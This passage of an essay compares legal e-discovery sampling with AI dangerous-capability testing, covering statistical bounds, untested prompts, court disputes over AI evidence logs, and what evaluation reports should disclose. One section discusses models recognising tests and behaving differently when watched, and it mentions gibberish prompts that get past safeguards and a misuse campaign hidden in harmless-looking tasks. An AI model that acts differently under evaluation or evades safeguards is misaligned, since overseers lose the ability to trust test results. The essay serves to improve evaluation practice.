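where FN (false negatives) is the number of relevant documents in the pile and TN (true negatives) is the number of irrelevant ones. Lawyers want this figure to be low. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

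Suppose the pile holds a million documents, and lawyers read 1,500 of them and find nothing relevant. By the rule of three, at most about 0.2% of the pile, or 2,000 documents, is relevant. A judge can weigh the risk of missing up to 2,000 relevant documents against the cost of looking further. If the case is important enough, the company can read the other 998,500, and then relevant documents can be missed only through reviewers' mistakes.

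If evaluators put 1,500 prompts to a model and get no dangerous output, the upper bound is again 0.2%. But this limits only the rate of dangerous outputs, and the number of future uses has no limit. Ten million uses like the ones tested could still produce 20,000 dangerous outputs. To bring that down to one, evaluators would need to run about 30 million prompts, three times the number of uses, without a dangerous output.

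The bound also covers only prompts drawn the same way as the evaluators' sample. If they sampled single questions in English, they have no bound for a 50-message conversation or for an agent that can order laboratory supplies. The lawyers' sample has no such gap, since every document in the pile had the same chance of selection.

### Documents exist before the search

In McPeek, the judge's decision couldn't change which emails were on the Justice Department's backup tapes. A model's answer doesn't exist until someone prompts the model, and a different prompt, tool or token budget might produce a different answer.

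A model's weights are fixed before the test and in some sense already contain its abilities, much as the unrestored tapes contained the emails. This is why evaluators can reasonably speak of finding an ability rather than creating one. But nobody can read all of a model's abilities from its weights the way someone could read every email on a restored tape. What a model achieves also depends on things outside its weights, such as its harness and the websites it can reach.

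Discovery is also a poor remedy when nobody has run the relevant test, because it mainly makes people hand over evidence they already have. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes K.W. v. Armstrong, a lawsuit over a formula that Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets. The plaintiffs obtained the formula, its weights and its training data. They also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, but the state had never run any.

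### Nobody can list the places to look

A list of custodians can be incomplete. In Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case brought by authors, Meta's searches left out an internal database that showed approvals for acquiring pirated books. The plaintiffs learned of it from a hyperlink in another document, according to Cen and colleagues, and in November 2025 the court ordered Meta to search it. The missing database had a name and a location, and adding it to the search fixed that omission.

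Evaluators have no comparable list to complete. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Almost all of them are gibberish, but some gibberish gets past a model's safeguards. Each prompt can also be combined with different tools, budgets and kinds of fine-tuning. A threat model narrows these combinations to a set people can test, but it relies on guesses about what an attacker would try.

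### Better methods can change the answer

Better search software may also find emails that an older program missed. If an archive contains 10,000 relevant emails and the new program finds 9,000 of them where the old one found 7,000, the number still missing has fallen from 3,000 to 1,000. But when a better harness lets a model solve 20 more hacking tasks, nobody knows how many it could solve with a harness that doesn't exist yet.

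Better elicitation also increases the danger itself, because attackers can use the same harness. In discovery, better search software doesn't make a missed email more damaging to the people it concerns.

### A model can react to the test

Emails don't change depending on who reads them. People can delete them or write more carefully once they expect a lawsuit, but courts can punish the destruction of evidence and may let a jury assume that the missing material was unfavourable.

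A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which undermines the statistics as well as the individual result. If a model recognised all 1,500 prompts as tests, the 0.2% bound applies only to prompts it recognises, which may matter least. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

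Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for a long-term goal beyond the task. That makes coordinated deception across many tests less likely. But he thought it very difficult to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test.

### When one failure is enough

A single document can decide a lawsuit, so lawyers can't judge a search only by the proportion it missed. The email that contradicted Zubulake's supervisor was one of more than 8,000 on the restored tapes. Still, the amount in dispute roughly limits what a missed document can cost, so a judge can decide how much searching to order.

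The harms that evaluators worry about start at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If one in 10,000 dangerous outputs led to a successful attack, the 20,000 dangerous outputs still possible after a clean test would lead to two attacks. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and most harmful answers probably cause no harm, but a failure rate of 0.2% can be unacceptable for a model even when it would be excellent for a document search.

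### Two replies

A defender of the comparison could point out that discovery also continues after the first search. Rule 26 requires a party to correct or supplement an earlier response in good time if it learns that the response was materially incomplete or wrong. A developer could accept the same duty. If someone found a prompt that made a cleared model useful for weapons work, the developer would have to reopen its assessment immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled report.

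The duty to supplement earlier answers is a good rule to borrow, and the EU Code's requirement to reassess a model after a material change already resembles it. But it fixes only part of the problem with the comparison. A litigant supplements an answer about documents that already existed, whereas a developer's answer may have been correct for the tools of the time and become wrong later. The duty also depends on the developer learning of the problem, and an attacker who finds a better prompt has no reason to report it. Finally, lawsuits usually end within a few years, while people can keep modifying an open-weight model for as long as they have a copy.

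The other reply is that evaluators can add harnesses, languages and threat models, just as courts can add sources, as the one in Kadrey did. They should, and if several very different additions turn up nothing new, that is some evidence that the next one won't either. But each addition to a custodian list leaves fewer places unsearched, while evaluators can't count how many combinations of harness, language and threat model remain untested. The reply works best for a narrow claim, for example that a model can't complete a particular simulated attack with any of five named harnesses.

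### Where a search does work

Discovery is a much better guide when evaluators want to know what has already happened. A developer's records about a model are finite, and someone can search them, sample them or read them all.

| Record | What a search can help establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and logs | Whether the model had seen a test's answers | Answers in paraphrase |
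| Test transcripts | Whether a grader overlooked a success or an agent exceeded its task | Anything that would happen only in tests nobody ran |
| Incident reports | Which harms people have noticed | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |
| User logs | How people have used the model so far | Use on other people's computers, and future use |

Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs was a search of this kind, and it shows the limits of sampling. If each of the three incidents it found had occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,500 runs would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no incidents would have put the upper bound on affected runs at about 280, which would have been correct but not very useful. Because the archive was finite, Anthropic could avoid the problem by reviewing every run.

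Evaluators who sample transcripts should include those that a grader has already marked as harmless. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows why with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and never read the other four million. Based on a sample, the unread documents include an estimated 80,000 responsive ones, so the search appears to have found 76% of the total (250,000 ÷ 330,000). But samples of the reviewed documents show that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 and wrongly accepted 25,000, so the search actually found 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000).

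The article's author works for a company that sells document-review services and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. But he cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. In that study, an elusion sample indicated that one review had found 100% of the responsive documents, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Courts in two large cases, over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and the price of insulin, refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

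When the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI gave them two virtual machines on which to search its training data for their articles. After the publishers had spent over 150 hours gathering evidence, the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. Cen and colleagues report that the parties now appear to have agreed on two automated searches, one for web addresses and one for six-word sequences. Evaluators could use the same methods to check whether a benchmark's answers leaked into training, but like the publishers, they would miss reworded text.

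### The ChatGPT logs

The same litigation produced a long dispute over user logs. The publishers wanted experts to analyze them for several purposes, including to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed false statements to the Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations out of the tens of billions OpenAI had preserved. Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI offered 20 million and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. She found that the other conversations were also relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the originals, which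 bears on OpenAI's fair use defence.

In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce the whole sample. He accepted that users had real privacy interests but thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order protected those interests. He reviewed the magistrate's rulings deferentially and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

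The number of records was not decisive. In September 2025, the court had refused OpenAI's request for tens of thousands of entries from the Times' internal AI tool. It found them irrelevant to the main copyright questions and, in any case, too burdensome to review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025).

Evaluators face OpenAI's choice whenever they look for misuse in user logs. Keywords from an existing threat model will mostly find the misuse it describes. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code relied on tasks that looked harmless, and a keyword search could easily have missed many of them. A random sample might reveal something unexpected, but it would contain very few attacks. If evaluators found nothing dangerous in a random 20 million of 20 billion conversations, as many as 3,000 dangerous conversations could remain in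 the rest. Evaluators need both kinds of search, but even together these would cover only what users have already tried.

A finite record is also useful only if it is preserved. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs from then on, but later ended that requirement. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026) and opposed the motion in August. One possible penalty would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-conversation sample (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the sample could be unrepresentative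 despite its size.

### A proposed test for access in court

Cen and colleagues think that litigants who challenge AI systems often can't justify a request for evidence without knowing what the system does, and can't find that out without the evidence. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had a version of this problem with the accuracy of a review tool. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. One defendant who did get the code could point to a flaw in a similar program, which experts had found only because an earlier court had ordered disclosure of that program.

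The paper proposes that judges decide such disputes in three steps:

1. **Compare what each side has.** The judge looks at access to models, data, documentation, user logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the party making it can already prove its claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. **Weigh benefit against risk.** The judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The requested access must have at least as high a ratio of benefit to risk as that minimum.
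3. **Consider alternatives.** The party with the evidence may offer a different form of access if it is equally useful for proving the claim and doesn't lower the ratio.

The third step is the most useful for model testing. A developer that won't share its model's weights with an outside evaluator might instead offer a low-refusal version of the model, internal test results and enough computing power for the evaluator to run its own tests. The evaluator can then ask whether these would support the same conclusion as access to the weights.

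The second step has two problems. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requesting party would have to spend to create equivalent access for itself, but access can be expensive to recreate and still prove very little. Comparing ratios of benefit to risk also favours small requests. Suppose the minimum access has a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $10,000, while fuller access has a benefit of $900,000 and a risk of $100,000. The fuller request fails because its ratio is 9 and the minimum's is 10, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by $800,000, compared with $90,000 for the minimum.

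The paper's own example also shows that a dispute about an AI system can call for an experiment rather than a search of records. A publisher finds that a model reproduces its articles, and the developer replies that the model is just predicting predictable journalistic language. The minimum access in this case is permission to query the models. The publisher could then test whether models released before an article appeared fail to reproduce it while similar models released afterwards succeed. If the later models also fail, though, the publisher may only have used the wrong prompts. The developer may also have retired the older models, in which case it could offer a search of the training data instead.

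### What a test report should state

An elusion test is informative because its sample comes from a known set of documents. Evaluators can't define a set that contains all of a model's behaviour, but they can describe the part they sampled, and some already do. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reports that in one such disclosure, SecureBio said OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release, but that it got four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also said it had reduced the scope of its assessment, so readers know not to treat it as a full one.

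For the 1,500 prompts without a dangerous output, a report should state:

- where the prompts came from and how the evaluators chose them
- the model version, harness, tools and token budget, and whether the model could refuse
- how often the grader caught dangerous outputs that the evaluators had planted as a check
- the resulting bound, and the important uses it doesn't cover
- what would reopen the assessment.

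The last item could include a new tool, permission to fine-tune the model, a public result that beats the report's own scores, or a serious incident. It should be specific enough for an outsider to recognise when one of these has happened. For example, "any published harness with which the model completes more than 20 of the 32 steps" would let anyone who ran such a harness tell the developer that its earlier result no longer supports the claim, whereas "significant new information" would leave the developer to decide what counts.
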